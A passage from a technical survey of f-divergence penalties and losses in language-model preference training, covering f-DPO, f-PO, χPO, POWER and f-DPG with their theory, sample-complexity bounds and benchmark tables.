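where the average runs over prompts. With π_ref as the second policy, a well-calibrated reference and a small divergence guarantee a well-calibrated result. They present this as a benefit of f-DPO, which reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence when they trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews.

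The guarantee is useful only for very small changes, because calibration error never exceeds 1 and the bound rises above 1 once the KL passes 0.125 nats. Even the mild change of style in the earlier example with 500 word choices had a KL of 10 nats.

The experiment on HH treated each pair as a two-way prediction and tracked calibration error at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Error rose during training, but it rose less with a larger β. This supports the general link between drift and poor calibration, though a two-way choice is a much simpler prediction than the distribution over whole responses in the theorem.

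### f-PO: a different measure of fit

f-DPO changes the penalty, which changes the policy that training aims for. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reverse KL penalty, so its target is still π_β, the optimum under that penalty, but it changes the divergence used to measure how far the policy is from this target. With unlimited capacity and perfect optimization, every choice of this divergence would give the same policy, π_β.

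In practice, f-PO compares two distributions over a small set of responses to the same prompt. For a preference pair, the policy predicts that the preferred response wins with probability p = σ(β·log u_w − β·log u_l), and the label puts this probability at 1 − ε, where ε is a small smoothing constant. The loss is the f-divergence between the two:

L = (1 − ε)·f(p/(1 − ε)) + ε·f((1 − p)/ε).

With f(u) = −log u and ε close to zero, this is −log p, the DPO loss. DPO therefore penalizes reverse KL from π_ref but fits the resulting target by forward KL. Choosing f(u) = u log u instead fits the target by reverse KL and gives EXO, an earlier method. (Han and colleagues use the opposite names for the two directions.) The choice matters most for pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. As p approaches zero, DPO's loss grows without limit, whereas EXO's levels off at log(1/ε). A confidently misranked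 pair therefore has little influence under EXO, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if it is right.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) object in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* that the pairwise version no longer targets π_β. For example, if 70% of labelers prefer one response to another, DPO's loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%. With ε = 0.001, EXO's loss is lowest at 94%, because it compares the prediction with each near-certain label separately and does not average the labels correctly. The full version of f-PO avoids this problem but needs a reward model and many samples per prompt.

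Han and colleagues tested six divergences on Pythia 2.8B. The α-divergence with α = 0.1, which is close to EXO, did best. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and against the preferred responses in the data.

| Method | Reddit summaries, vs SFT | Reddit summaries, vs preferred | HH, vs SFT | HH, vs preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
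| EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| f-PO, best α | 84.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 56.0% |

The DPO and EXO figures come from the earlier EXO paper. When the methods instead trained on responses scored by a reward model, f-PO still beat EXO in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, against the preferred summaries, f-PO scored 60.0% and EXO 64.0%.

Han and colleagues combined f-PO with SimPO for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. SimPO drops π_ref and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline's, the combination raised the length-controlled win rate over plain SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points across four models. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, one model gained 4.8 points and the others changed by half a point or less. We can learn little from these results about staying close to π_ref,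 because it no longer appears in the loss. f-PO also had an advantage in the comparison, because Han and colleagues reported its best result over a range of α.

### Both methods at one β

Kim and colleagues reran f-DPO and f-PO on HH, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B model and using the same β, learning rate and batch size for every loss.

| Loss | Win rate vs preferred | Win rate vs SFT | Entropy |
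|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared as in χPO | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 |
| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.30 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.53 |
| f-PO, reverse KL (EXO) | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.32 |

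Forward KL again gives the highest entropy of any preference-trained model, but the resulting model is close to the one before preference training. Its win rate against the preferred responses is only one point higher, and its entropy is slightly lower. It seems to have stayed diverse mainly because it learned little from the preference data. The model trained with the chi-squared loss won slightly more often than the DPO model on HH and slightly less often on Reddit summaries (46.0% against 47.0%).

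DPO does far better here than in Han and colleagues' comparison. When both methods are compared against the SFT model, f-PO with α = 0.1 leads DPO by 4 points instead of 22.5. The setups aren't identical, but a gap that depends this much on the DPO baseline is weak evidence that the divergence itself helps.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), keeps the true optimum and changes only how much weight each pair gets. It estimates the odds that the rejected response wins, which at the optimum equal (u_l/u_w)^β. Any strictly convex function h gives a valid loss for this estimate, and one choice of h gives DPO. In the 70% example, every such loss is lowest at 70%. Their best version won 57.0% of comparisons against the preferred responses and 77.0% against the SFT model, with an entropy of 3.01, higher than DPO's. Because BPO got these results without changing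 the penalty or the target, some of the apparent effect of the divergence in other experiments may come from how pairs are weighted.

### Regularization that adapts to the response

Pipano and colleagues built SquaredPO on the nonconvex function f(u) = ½(log u)², which gives the link (log u)/u. This is DPO with β replaced by β/u, so regularization strengthens as a response becomes rarer. The change is meant to stop the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses from falling together.

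Pipano and colleagues give a theoretical argument that preventing the fall requires c, the value of u that minimizes f, to be at least 1. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it also corresponds to a problem whose penalty covers only those responses. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, the solution to that problem gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. The value of c is 0.37 for DPO, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO.

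However, the criterion depends on how one writes f. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f changes neither the divergence nor the loss, but it moves its minimum. The function u log u − u + 1 has its minimum at 1 and gives exactly the DPO loss. Any advantage of SquaredPO must therefore come from the shape of its link function.

The link peaks at u = e, so raising a preferred response beyond 2.7 times its reference probability lowers its implicit reward. The link is very steep when u is small. At β = 0.01, with the preferred response's probability unchanged, SquaredPO predicts a 99% chance that the preferred response wins once the rejected response has become a hundred times less likely, compared with 10²⁰⁰ times for DPO.

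Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with all three methods, each at β = 0.01. The table gives win rates against the model before training.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

SquaredPO does not deteriorate but barely improves on the original model. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The loss clearly restrains drift, but a larger β would restrain DPO too, and the experiment didn't test one. Pipano and colleagues also didn't tune β for SquaredPO, which might do better with a smaller value.

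Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, instead tuned the shape of the link for each model. They applied the α-family link to SimPO's length-normalized probability:

implicit reward = β·(1 − π(y|x)^(−α/|y|))/α,

where |y| is the number of tokens. As α approaches 0, this becomes SimPO's logarithm. On AlpacaEval 2, tuning α raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 42.1% to 45.4% with one set of preference labels and from 51.7% to 53.0% with another. For Gemma 2 9B it rose only from 73.7% to 74.1%, and the raw win rate fell. A slightly positive α worked best.

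Gupta and colleagues point out that f-DPO found no benefit from moving α away from 0, and attribute the difference to length normalization. This is plausible because the average probability per token stays in a narrow range, while the density ratio of a whole response can vary by many orders of magnitude and saturate the loss. But AlphaPO has no reference policy, so its α changes the shape of the reward, not a penalty on distance from π_ref.

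*DPO Kernels* (2025) combines even more changes. It transforms the model's outputs with an adjustable mixture of kernels, which are functions that measure similarity at different scales. It also offers several divergences, including Jensen–Shannon and the Wasserstein distance, which is not an f-divergence. With so many changes, it would be hard to attribute an improvement over DPO to the divergence.

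### Divergences between good and bad responses

A third group of methods uses an f-divergence to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the distributions of the two kinds. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) gives the general loss as

L = −E_{D⁺}[g(r̂)] + E_{D⁻}[f*(g(r̂))],

where r̂ is the policy's implicit reward, g is an increasing function and f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined as f*(t) = max over u of (u·t − f(u)). The lowest possible value of this loss is −D_f(D⁺, D⁻), so minimizing it trains the implicit reward to tell the two distributions apart as well as that divergence allows.

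Total variation can be used here because the loss doesn't need to recover a reward from f′. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) notes that total variation corresponds to KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and that Jensen–Shannon and KL correspond to two similar methods, BCO and KLDO. The divergence in these losses measures how different good responses are from bad ones, so changing f does not by itself change how strongly training penalizes distance from π_ref.

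## How much data each divergence needs

The χPO theorem measures a policy by its average true reward. Much of the related theory subtracts the penalty from that reward, which can make the goal far easier to reach.

### True reward and penalized reward

The penalized reward is J_β(π) = J(π) − β·D_f(π, π_ref), where J(π) is again the average true reward. Suppose π_ref gives a good answer, with true reward 1, 1% of the time and a useless answer, with true reward 0, the rest of the time. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good answer only 6% of the time. The untrained model, π_ref, is just 0.025 below this optimum in penalized reward, so it meets an error tolerance of 0.03 without any data, even though its true reward is 0.99 below the best possible.

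Under reverse KL at the same β, the optimal policy gives the good answer 99.6% of the time, and the untrained model's penalized reward is 0.53 below the optimum. Closing that gap requires data on the good answer, which the untrained model rarely gives. A small error in penalized reward is therefore useful only if the policy that maximizes penalized reward is itself good.

### Why the coverage factor disappears

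Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study how many samples n it takes to learn a policy whose penalized reward is within ε of the best possible. In a contextual bandit, the policy sees a prompt, gives one response and receives one reward. The data consist of responses sampled from π_ref, each with a noisy reward, and an extension covers Bradley–Terry comparisons. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm is given a class of functions that contains the true reward function.

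Getting within ε of the maximum true reward takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. Getting within ε of the maximum penalized reward can take only on the order of 1/ε, because the penalized objective curves around its maximum. A small reward error e shifts the policy in proportion to e, which lowers the objective by about e². With n samples, e shrinks as 1/√n, so this loss shrinks as 1/n.

The size of the shift depends on f. At the optimum, r = β·f′(u) plus a constant for the prompt. If that constant stays fixed and the estimated reward of one response is too high by e, its density ratio rises by about e/(β·f″(u)). Multiplying the change in probability by e and summing over responses gives, up to a constant factor,

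loss ≈ E_ref[e²/f″(u)]/β.

For reverse KL, f″(u) = 1/u, so the loss is E_π[e²]/β, the squared error averaged over the policy's own responses. Data from π_ref control this error only if they cover those responses. If f is strongly convex, meaning f″(u) ≥ m for some m > 0 and all u, the loss is at most E_ref[e²]/(mβ). This bound has no coverage factor because it averages the error over the distribution that produced the data.

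Chi-squared has m = 2, and the mixed penalty in χPO has m = 1. Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α family have no positive m, because their f″ falls to zero as u grows.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for strongly convex f, about log(N)/(mβε) samples suffice, where N is the size of the reward class, and that some problems need that many. Their algorithm, f-CB, fits the rewards by least squares and maximizes the penalized objective without correcting for uncertainty.

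The reverse KL result relies on pessimism, so the KL-PCB algorithm lowers each estimated reward by a margin that grows with its uncertainty. The proof bounds the loss by the squared error in the estimated rewards under a policy between the estimated optimum and the true one. If some estimates are too high, this intermediate policy may concentrate on the overestimated responses. If every estimate is too low, moving toward the estimated optimum takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors, so the data need to cover only the true optimum's responses. About D²/(βε) samples are enough, where D² measures how well data from π_ref determine rewards on those responses. D² is about 100 in the 1% example if we assume no relation between the two rewards.

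The nearly matching lower bound is of order C/(βε), where C is the optimal policy's largest density ratio. D² can exceed C when there are many prompts and responses, but it can also be much smaller than C. For example, if a rare response's reward is always the sum of two common responses' rewards, it can be learned from data on the common ones.

Zhao and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 possible responses and three reference policies. The shortfall depended on the reference policy under KL, but was nearly the same for all three policies under chi-squared once the sample was large. Each shortfall is measured against that divergence's own optimum, so the simulations don't show which penalty gives higher true reward.

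### Where coverage returns

The missing coverage factor comes back through β. Let π be any policy that the trained policy π̂ should match. If π̂ is within ε of the best penalized reward under chi-squared, then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + β·χ²(π, π_ref), where ε is about 1/(βn).

As in the χPO theorem, the best β balances the two terms. The total is then about √(χ²/n), so getting within ε of π's true reward takes about χ²/ε² samples. In the 1% example, the policy that always gives the good answer has a chi-squared divergence of 99, so getting within 0.1 of its true reward would take roughly 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

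Strong convexity also doesn't correct systematic errors. If labelers consistently overrate confident answers, the estimate converges to the wrong reward as more labels are added. The theorem assumes that the observed rewards are correct on average, which excludes such errors.

### Collecting comparisons during training

An algorithm that can request new comparisons doesn't have to rely on π_ref's coverage. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze this online setting in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. They assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward belongs to a known finite class. Much as in f-DPO, the derivative f′ must be invertible and undefined at zero, which rules out pure chi-squared and total variation.

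Their first algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, refits the reward, and adds a bonus to responses whose rewards are still uncertain. An online algorithm can try a promising response and learn from the result. KL-PCB can't, so it subtracts a margin for uncertainty instead. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in penalized reward grows only as log T. It also grows with 1/β and with the eluder dimension, a measure of how many comparisons can still reveal something new about the reward.

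The bonus takes a lot of computation, so the second algorithm instead samples responses in proportion to π_ref(y|x)/f″(u). This is the sensitivity from the offline analysis, so the algorithm samples most where a reward error would shift the policy most. For reverse KL, the rule reduces to sampling from the current policy. For chi-squared mixed with KL, a response's sampling weight levels off as its density ratio grows. In some rounds, the algorithm instead favors a high estimated reward for one response and a low one for the other, in case the estimates are badly wrong. The shortfall shrinks as 1/T, but this is guaranteed only in the limit of large T.

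The choice of divergence affects the first bound through a factor, the largest value of 1/(u·f″(u)). This factor is 1 for reverse KL and below 1 for the mixed penalty u log u + (u − 1)², so Wu and colleagues conclude that the mixed penalty has the tighter bound. The improvement may be tiny, because the mixed penalty's factor is 1/(1 + 2u) at the response with the smallest u, which is 0.98 if that response has become a hundred times less likely. For forward KL, the factor equals the largest density ratio, so the bound can be much looser.

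Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small problem with ten possible responses and a linear reward. The second algorithm did better, but sampling from the current policy with no bonus was also competitive. They didn't test either algorithm on a language model.

### When staying close isn't enough

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) object that a policy can stay close to π_ref and still exploit errors in the data. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a bad response with little data looks good by chance and gains probability. In Type II, a good response with little data looks bad for the same reason and loses probability, which can damage a model that was already good.

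The proof of Type I uses three responses with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The initial model gives them probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%, the best that the policy class allows. Each of N comparisons involves the bad response with probability 1/N. In at least 9.9% of datasets, the bad response appears in exactly one comparison and wins it. DPO then raises its probability to one third for every β, even if the other two responses have their correct relative weights. True reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67, although the new policy's reverse KL is only 0.10 nats. The same happens with χPO for any β up to 1/3.

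A larger β doesn't help DPO, because DPO's loss on a single unopposed comparison keeps falling as the winner becomes more likely. An explicit KL penalty with bounded reward estimates and a large enough β would have kept the policy near π_ref. The proof therefore shows a weakness in DPO-style losses, but it doesn't show that every divergence penalty fails. As Rashidinejad and Tian note, the result for χPO doesn't contradict χPO's theorem, because the data don't come from π_ref. The theorem also requires the policy class to contain the optimum of χPO's objective, and this class doesn't. The preprint concluded that a small divergence provides too little pessimism, but the conference version (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) limits this conclusion to KL.

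In the Type II example, the initial model gives the only good response 58% of the time. One unlucky comparison lowers this to 33% under both DPO and χPO.

Their remedy for Type I, POWER, drops the divergence from π_ref. It looks for a policy that does well under the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparisons, and adds a bonus for weighted entropy,

H_w(π) = −Σ_y w(y)·π(y|x)·log π(y|x).

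Setting w(y) to one over the response's length gives a DPO-like loss on average log-probability per token, plus a likelihood term. The derivation needs a convexity-like condition on the reward class. POWER's guarantee concerns true reward, and its error shrinks as 1/√N. The guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers one comparator and doesn't require responses from π_ref. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the length weighting reduces the entropy term in the bound to about 18, compared with up to 11,500 for ordinary entropy.

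POWER fixes the Type I example but not the Type II one, so POWER-DL adds dynamic labels. During training, each label drifts toward the value at which the pair's gradient is zero. The model learns frequently compared pairs before their labels have moved far, while rare pairs soon stop affecting it. The proof treats each pair separately, but in most language datasets nearly every pair appears once, so any benefit there must depend on how the network generalizes between similar pairs.

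The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 8.0% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 4.8% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| HelpSteer2, model's own responses | 33.4% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
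| UltraFeedback, model's own responses | 33.4% | 44.2% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

χPO does much worse than DPO on existing responses and about as well on the model's own, as one would expect if its assumption about the data matters in practice. The starting models differ too, so the comparison isn't clean. POWER beats DPO in all four settings, but its lead over SimPO, which also drops π_ref and normalizes for length, ranges from −0.7 to 4.2 points.

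### An unknown data distribution

PEPO, Barla and colleagues' ensemble method, which outperformed χPO in their experiments, also does not assume that the data come from π_ref. It puts the ensemble's models on a common scale, then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value any model assigns it.

The guarantee applies to reward penalized by reverse KL. With X prompts and A possible responses, the shortfall is at most of order √(C*·X·A²/N), where C* is now the comparator's average density ratio relative to the data distribution. This bound doesn't depend on β, so when β is small it is nearly a guarantee about true reward. A second bound shrinks as 1/(βN) but depends on the comparator's largest density ratio.

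Neither bound is informative for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens. Even for one prompt, the theorem would require an ensemble of about 800 models, while the main experiments worked well with two or three. Exact sampling requires drawing a response from one model and rejecting it if the others assign it too low a probability, which takes many attempts when their distributions differ. Barla and colleagues mostly used a faster token-by-token approximation. They list a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data distribution as an open problem.

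### Adding ratings

One-sided comparisons lack information about reward gaps, so *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimated gap to each pair. Its RDPO loss subtracts a multiple of this gap from DPO's margin. With the right multiple, the error is of order √(C_max·min(E_DPO, E_rating)), where E_DPO and E_rating are the mean squared errors from comparisons alone and from ratings alone. Accurate ratings thus reduce the error and poor ones do little harm, but choosing the multiple requires knowing how accurate the ratings are.

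C_max is the worst coverage of any policy in the class. χPO replaces log u with log u + γu, which makes the amount of data needed depend on the coverage of the optimal policy instead of C_max, if the data come from π_ref. Viano and colleagues report that the chi-squared term can make training numerically unstable.

The table below compares the guarantees, omitting logarithms, constants and factors that depend on the range of rewards. C* is the comparator's average density ratio, d is the eluder dimension, and K is POWER's coverage coefficient.

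| Method | Divergence or bonus | Goal | Main assumptions | Samples for error ε | Can it run on a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PCB | Reverse KL | Penalized reward | Data from π_ref, known reward class | D²/(βε) | Only with approximate uncertainty estimates |
| f-CB | Strongly convex f, such as chi-squared | Penalized reward | Data from π_ref, known reward class | 1/(mβε) | In principle, with a reward model and reinforcement learning |
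| χPO | Chi-squared plus KL | True reward | Data from π_ref, policy class contains the optimum | C*/ε² | Yes |
| Online, with bonus | f′ invertible and undefined at zero | Penalized reward | New comparisons, finite reward class | d/(βε), times the divergence's factor | Costly, untested |
| Online, derivative-based | Same | Penalized reward | Same | Proportional to 1/ε, for large samples | In principle, untested |
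| POWER | Weighted entropy | True reward | Data cover the comparator, regular reward class | K⁴/ε² | Yes |
| PEPO | Reverse KL | Penalized reward | Finite prompts and responses | C*·X·A²/ε² | Yes, with approximate sampling |
| RDPO with chi-squared | Chi-squared plus KL | Reward penalized by KL | Data from π_ref, rating gaps | C*/ε², or fewer with accurate ratings | Yes, but can be unstable |

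## Forward KL and matching a target distribution

Researchers use forward KL both as a penalty, β·KL(π_ref‖π), and as a measure, KL(p‖π), of how well the policy fits a target distribution p that already includes the reward. As noted earlier, training with the penalty is not equivalent to fitting any fixed target, so the two uses need separate treatment.

### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

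Fix a prompt and maximize E[r] − β·KL(π_ref‖π), with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives r + β·π_ref/π = λ, so

π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)).

Here λ must be larger than the highest reward. As λ increases from there, the sum of the probabilities falls from infinity to zero, so exactly one value makes them sum to one. That value usually has to be found numerically, which is why *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls the solution implicit.

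The earlier example had three responses. The good and middling ones each had a reference probability of 0.49, and the bad one, which the proxy overrates, had a probability of 0.02. The table compares the exact optima.

| β | Bad response, reverse KL | Bad response, forward KL | Middling response, reverse KL | Middling response, forward KL | True quality, reverse KL | True quality, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
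| 1 | 3% | 3% | 44% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 30% | 25% | 24% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 64% | 9% | 12% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 82% | 0.6% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Forward KL does protect the middling response, which has the lowest proxy reward. Density ratios average 1 under π_ref, so the top-scoring response has u ≥ 1 and λ is at most β above its reward. If proxy rewards span a range R, no response can become rarer by a factor of more than 1 + R/β. χPO limits increases to the same factor. Reverse KL allows decreases by a factor of up to exp(R/β).

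Forward KL does not limit increases in this way. Average true quality is 0.74 before training. With the best β for each penalty, it rises to 0.76 under forward KL, 0.79 under reverse KL and 0.86 under chi-squared.

The gap widens as the bad response becomes rarer. Suppose its reference probability is 10⁻⁹ and the other two share the rest equally. At β = 0.1, the forward KL optimum still gives it 62.5%, while the reverse KL optimum gives it about one chance in 77 million. Forward KL averages over π_ref's responses, so it penalizes taking probability from ordinary responses but barely depends on where that probability goes. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto the bad response adds only 0.01 nats of forward KL, compared with 0.15 nats of reverse KL. Under forward KL, a β above 0.27 makes the bad response's probability negligible but leaves a third of the probability on the middling response.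 True quality then peaks at 0.80 under forward KL, while reverse KL with a well-chosen β reaches 0.90.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds how far a policy learned from n comparisons falls short of the best penalized reward. The bound shrinks as 1/√n under forward KL and as 1/n under reverse KL. The proofs assume that every policy within some KL distance of π_ref has density ratios below a constant. That constant can be very large, since in the 10⁻⁹ example a policy only 0.01 nats away in forward KL has a density ratio of ten million.

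Forward KL penalties also appear under other names, such as a supervised likelihood term on responses sampled from π_ref. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that a common way of implementing the KL loss happens to minimize forward KL.

### KL-regularized training as fitting a target

Ordinary RLHF already fits a target distribution, because maximizing its objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the optimal policy π_β ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π_ref as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and π_β as the posterior.

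On this view, developers choose which distribution they want and, separately, how to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues point out that either choice can go wrong independently of the other. The target may not capture what people want, or the policy may not match the target.

The target also doesn't have to come from a reward. To ban curse words, one can remove every response containing a curse word from π_ref and rescale the remaining probabilities. A target can also constrain the distribution as a whole, for example by requiring that half of generated biographies be about women, a requirement that can't be expressed as a score for a single response.

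### Distributional policy gradients

Fitting a target by forward KL would be ordinary supervised learning if developers could sample from the target. Usually they can't, but they can sample from the policy and correct for the difference:

−∇KL(p‖π) = E_p[∇log π] = E_π[(p/π)·∇log π].

Distributional policy gradients (DPG) apply this formula by sampling a response from the current policy, computing its importance weight p/π, and changing the response's log-probability in proportion to the weight minus 1. Subtracting 1, the average weight under the policy, reduces noise without changing the average update. In the three-response example with π_β at β = 0.1 as the target, the initial weights are 1.4 for the good response, 0.2 for the middling one and 10.5 for the bad one.

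Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extend DPG to any f-divergence. Their method, f-DPG, uses

∇D_f(π, p) = E_π[f′(π/p)·∇log π],

so −f′(π/p) plays the part of a reward that changes as the policy does. For reverse KL and the target π_β, it reduces to the usual RLHF reward with its KL penalty.

The values of f′ given earlier for each divergence also apply here, with p in place of π_ref. Forward KL therefore gives a very large reward to responses that are far too rare but hardly penalizes those that are far too common. Total variation gives a reward of only ½ or −½, whatever the size of the mismatch.

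Computing p requires the normalizing constant Z. Under reverse KL, log Z adds the same amount to every response's reward and has no effect on the average update. Under forward KL, Z scales the whole update for a prompt, and under Jensen–Shannon and total variation it also affects which responses count as too common. Go and colleagues estimate Z by averaging π_ref·exp(r/β)/π over the policy's samples. The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy while the policy rarely produces responses that are likely under the target.

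### What f-DPG found for each divergence

Go and colleagues compared four divergences, mostly with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model writing texts of up to 40 tokens.

When the target favored positive sentiment, optimizing reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and low entropy. It reached the lowest reverse KL to the target but did not reduce the other three divergences. Reverse KL can't be used with a target that gives some responses zero probability, because the divergence is then infinite.

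Go and colleagues found that forward KL did worst when the target required a particular word, even when they measured the result in forward KL. They attribute this to noisy weights. The rarest word, "Wikileaks", appeared in about eight samples per million, so at the start of training roughly one sample in 125,000 would have a weight of 125,000 and the rest would have a weight of zero.

*Total variation.* This struggled when the policy started close to the target, since the reward still jumps between −½ and ½ for tiny mismatches.

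*Jensen–Shannon.* This was never far behind the best and offered a good compromise between alignment and diversity on every task in their comparison.

A further test used a target that the policy could match exactly, so all four divergences had the same optimum. Forward KL still lagged, and reverse KL lost entropy early but later recovered it. Some of the differences must therefore come from the path of training rather than from the optima. The ordering also held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on the sentiment task, though these are small models writing short texts.

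### Rejection sampling and verified answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler way to fit a target by forward KL. Developers sample responses from π_ref, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune on the rest as demonstrations. The remaining responses are exact samples from the filtered target, so they need no importance weights. For graded rewards, weighting each sample by exp(r/β) makes π_β the target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects KL-regularized training to this kind of reward-weighted fine-tuning.

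The approximation comes from the fixed sample. If π_ref writes a particular correct answer once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples will miss it 94% of the time. Pooling all responses that pass also gives easy prompts more influence, because they have more such responses.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the same filtered target but keep sampling from the policy as it trains. For a pass-or-fail check, Z is the share of π_ref's responses that pass, and the target is the limit of π_β as β falls to zero. Their method, α-DPG, fits this target with the α family, but they number the family in the opposite direction from the one used earlier, so α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL.

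They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for the proof checker Lean and tested it on 200 held-out problems. Values of α near 1 gave the highest success rate on a single attempt, similar to that of standard reinforcement learning, while α = 0.25 solved the most problems within 256 attempts. Training with α of 0.5 or below was unstable unless they clipped the rewards. At α = 0.25, this clipping takes effect from the start of training on any problem that the original model solves less than about 4% of the time, so on hard problems the method departs from the divergence it is named after.

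### Preferences as evidence about an ideal model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) drops the assumption that training should maximize a reward. It supposes that an ideal language model π* exists and that preferences reveal its probabilities:

P(a preferred to b) = π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ).

With γ = 0.5, a response four times as likely as another under the ideal model wins two-thirds of comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry model with γ·log π* as the reward, and it leads to three training methods.

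1. Preference maximum likelihood (PMLE) fits the formula directly to the comparisons. Its loss resembles DPO's without π_ref, and an explicit reverse KL penalty supplies the regularization.
2. Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's predicted win probabilities.
3. The reverse KL method maximizes the learned reward plus γ times the policy's entropy, with the usual penalty toward π_ref. Without the entropy term, it is RLHF.

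For all three methods, *Beyond RLHF* proves that KL(π*‖π̂), the forward KL from the ideal model to the trained one, shrinks as 1/n. For PMLE and distillation, the bound is of order C·log(|Π|/δ)/(γ²·n), where C measures how well the data cover the whole policy class. For the reverse KL method, C depends only on the policies implied by the reward models, which may be a much smaller class. *Beyond RLHF* uses this to explain why RLHF often beats DPO, although a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error.

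The proofs set β = 0, so they don't cover the penalty toward π_ref. They also assume that the policy class contains π* and that log-probabilities stay within a distance R of their average for the prompt. The hidden constants grow exponentially with R, which can be large because the log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by 100 nats.

Differences in length are also a problem for the preference assumption. If the ideal model's answers average one nat per token, a typical 200-token answer is e^100 times less likely than a typical 100-token answer. Even with γ = 0.1, the formula predicts odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the shorter answer.

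The entropy term also weakens the protection against rare, overrated responses. With this term, the optimum of the reverse KL method is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+γ))·exp(r/(β + γ)). When γ = β, the reference factor for a response with reference probability 10⁻⁹ rises to about 3·10⁻⁵.

*Beyond RLHF* tested the methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, comparing each with its closest existing counterpart. The counterpart of distillation is REBEL, which fits reward differences by squared error. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries with human-written ones. The table gives means over three seeds.

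| Method | Win rate, 2.8B | Reverse KL from π_ref, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B | Reverse KL from π_ref, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 64.4 | 55.6% | 54.5 |
| PMLE | 49.1% | 31.4 | 59.0% | 24.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0% | 25.7 | 82.5% | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 28.4 | 83.9% | 29.1 |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 24.9 | 82.0% | 24.4 |
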